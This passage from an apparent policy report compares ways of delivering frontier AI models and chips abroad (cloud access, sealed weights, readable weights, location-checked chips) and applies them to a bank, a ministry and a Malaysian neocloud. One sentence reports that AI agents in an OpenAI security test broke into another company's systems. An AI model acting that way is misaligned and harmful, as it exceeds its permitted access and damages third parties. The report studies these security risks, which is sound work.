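| 3 | Organised criminal groups, and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

These levels are now more a historical benchmark than a description of any laboratory. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and monitoring of all the model's activity inside the company. OpenAI does not rate itself on RAND's scale there, and outsiders cannot tell from a list of measures which attackers they would stop.

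Other evidence from 2026 suggests that OpenAI's security needed a lot of work. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that in August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said later that month that raising the security of its research systems had required substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays". It deserves some credit for accepting the delays, but a company that needed them was probably not ready to withstand the highest-priority operation of a major intelligence agency. Other laboratories' defences may be better or worse.

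Stronger models make the old levels harder to reach. If attackers can use a model that finds unknown flaws on its own, defences that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may no longer do so. A developer's own models can also be a danger. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into another company's systems. A developer now has to limit what its models can access during training and testing, as well as what its employees can access.

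Even perfect protection against theft would not restrain a lawful recipient, because it only keeps out people the developer has not approved. An approved customer that receives readable weights can run the model for a forbidden purpose or share a copy with an ally.

Delivery also gives thieves more places to steal from. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of losing a model to theft in a year, and gives readable copies to 20 customers who each have a 5% chance of losing theirs. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95²⁰, or about 65%. Even if the developer eliminated its own 1% risk, the total would only fall to about 64%.

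Weight security and sealed weights use many of the same tools, including encryption, attestation, confidential computing and a service that controls the keys. But sealed weights are kept on a customer's premises, where the guards and staff may take orders from the attacker. A developer that moved its best model there from its own data centre would therefore have weaker protection, even with identical chips and software.

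### The arrangements side by side

Each rating in the table is for a system that works as its supplier intends until the failure in the last column occurs. The ratings for offline licences are less certain than the others because nobody has built such licences into an AI chip.

| Arrangement | Speed of withdrawal | Supplier's sight of use | Resistance to a hostile holder | Customer's independence | Customer's privacy | Consequence of a single failure |
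|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud | Hours or less | High, unless the customer keeps the logs | High: the customer holds nothing | Low | Low to medium | An account is misused until someone notices; theft from the supplier exposes the model |
| Supplier-run data centre abroad | Hours or less for the service; the chips may stay | High | High against customers, low against the host state | Low for customers, higher for the host state | Low to medium | The host state gains chips and perhaps weights |
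| Sealed weights, constant contact | 30 minutes under Google's rule | Very low | Medium: no promise against sophisticated physical attacks | Low | High | One readable copy exposes the model everywhere |
| Sealed weights, air-gapped, yearly permit | Up to a year | None | Medium, with more time to attack unobserved | Medium | High | The same |
| Readable weights | Never | None | None | High | High | The supplier had no control left to lose |
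| Chips with location checks | Only future supplies | Location, little about use | Low: the holder can disconnect | High until it needs new chips | Medium to high | The supplier loses track of some chips |
| Chips with offline licences | When the licence runs out | Very low | Unproven | Low | High | A stolen licensing key could free every chip |

Sealed weights that need constant contact with the supplier are about as easy to withdraw as a cloud service, so they are a poor choice for a customer whose main worry is being cut off. Their advantage over the cloud for the customer is privacy. The supplier sees less of how the model is used than it would in the cloud, and a single failure does more damage, so it would need a good commercial reason to offer sealed weights.

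### A bank in an allied country

A bank in Norway, for example, would usually do best to use the supplier's cloud and encrypt its activity data with keys that only the bank holds. It wants the latest model and good protection against fraud, and has little use for hardware that will be outdated in three years. It also has as much interest as the supplier in finding a thief who is using its account. Because the bank holds the keys, the supplier is somewhat less able to investigate the bank itself, but this is acceptable for a regulated company with a lot to lose.

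The bank gives up independence, and it also faces a greater risk of being cut off than an American bank with the same contract. The June order targeted only foreign nationals, so if suppliers get better at verifying nationality, a similar order could cut off the Norwegian bank and leave its American competitors connected. Such an order would be politically easier for the US government, so better identity checks might make cut-offs more likely.

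The bank should therefore make sure its essential work, such as fraud checks on payments, can run on a second model. This could be an open-weight model on one eight-GPU server, for which the H100s would cost about $240,000. The model would probably be less capable than the cloud model, and the bank would have to test it regularly, but no supplier could withdraw it. A second cloud supplier would be cheaper and would help in a commercial dispute like Cursor's, but it would help less against the US government if both suppliers were American.

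### A ministry with an air-gapped network

A foreign ministry that keeps secrets from the supplier's government cannot use ordinary cloud access. Readable weights suit it best if a good enough model is available in that form. The ministry can then test the model, retrain it, and keep running it during a blockade without anyone's permission. However, it goes without the newest models from companies that do not release their weights, and its own staff must find and fix problems. The supplier's only remaining leverage is the contract and the ministry's wish for a later version.

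If the ministry needs a closed model, it could accept sealed weights with a yearly permit. Neither side will much like this compromise, because the permit might run out during a dispute with the supplier's government, and the supplier would be leaving its weights with an owner that might have a specialised laboratory. The supplier would be sensible to deliver a model it could bear to lose and keep its most dangerous one at home.

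Governments already worry about this kind of dependence in other equipment. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that concern about American control through embedded software was one reason Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying F-35 fighter jets. The ministry may have the same concern about a permit, even if the supplier renews it willingly.

The ministry could also buy its chips outright. The supplier would then have to rely on occasional visits to count them, or have no checks.

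### A neocloud where diversion is common

A neocloud in Malaysia that wants 10,000 chips presents nearly the opposite problem. It has no military secrets, but its customers may be using other companies to hide their identities, and the neocloud itself could disappear. Access to another company's cloud would not replace the chips, because the neocloud's business is renting out its own machines.

The most practical arrangement with a neocloud is to sell it chips and require location checks, site visits and regular evidence of who rents them. Location alone does not show who is using a chip, so CSIS recommends that cloud companies check their customers much as banks do, and monitor high-risk work. The neocloud gives up the privacy of its customer list and may lose clients who value secrecy. The supplier still cannot prevent a missing chip from being used.

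Delivering the chips in batches would give the supplier more influence. If it sent 2,500 at a time and inspected each batch before sending the next, a company that vanished after the first delivery would take 2,500 chips instead of 10,000. Batching would delay an honest neocloud, and it would do little against one that behaves well until the last batch arrives, because the supplier could then only threaten to withhold the next generation of chips.

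For a much larger cluster, an American operator could run the machines on the neocloud's site, as in Abu Dhabi. The operator could then close a suspicious account the same day, without waiting for an inspector. But the neocloud would mainly earn rent on a building instead of selling computing power, so it may reasonably prefer to buy fewer chips and run them itself.
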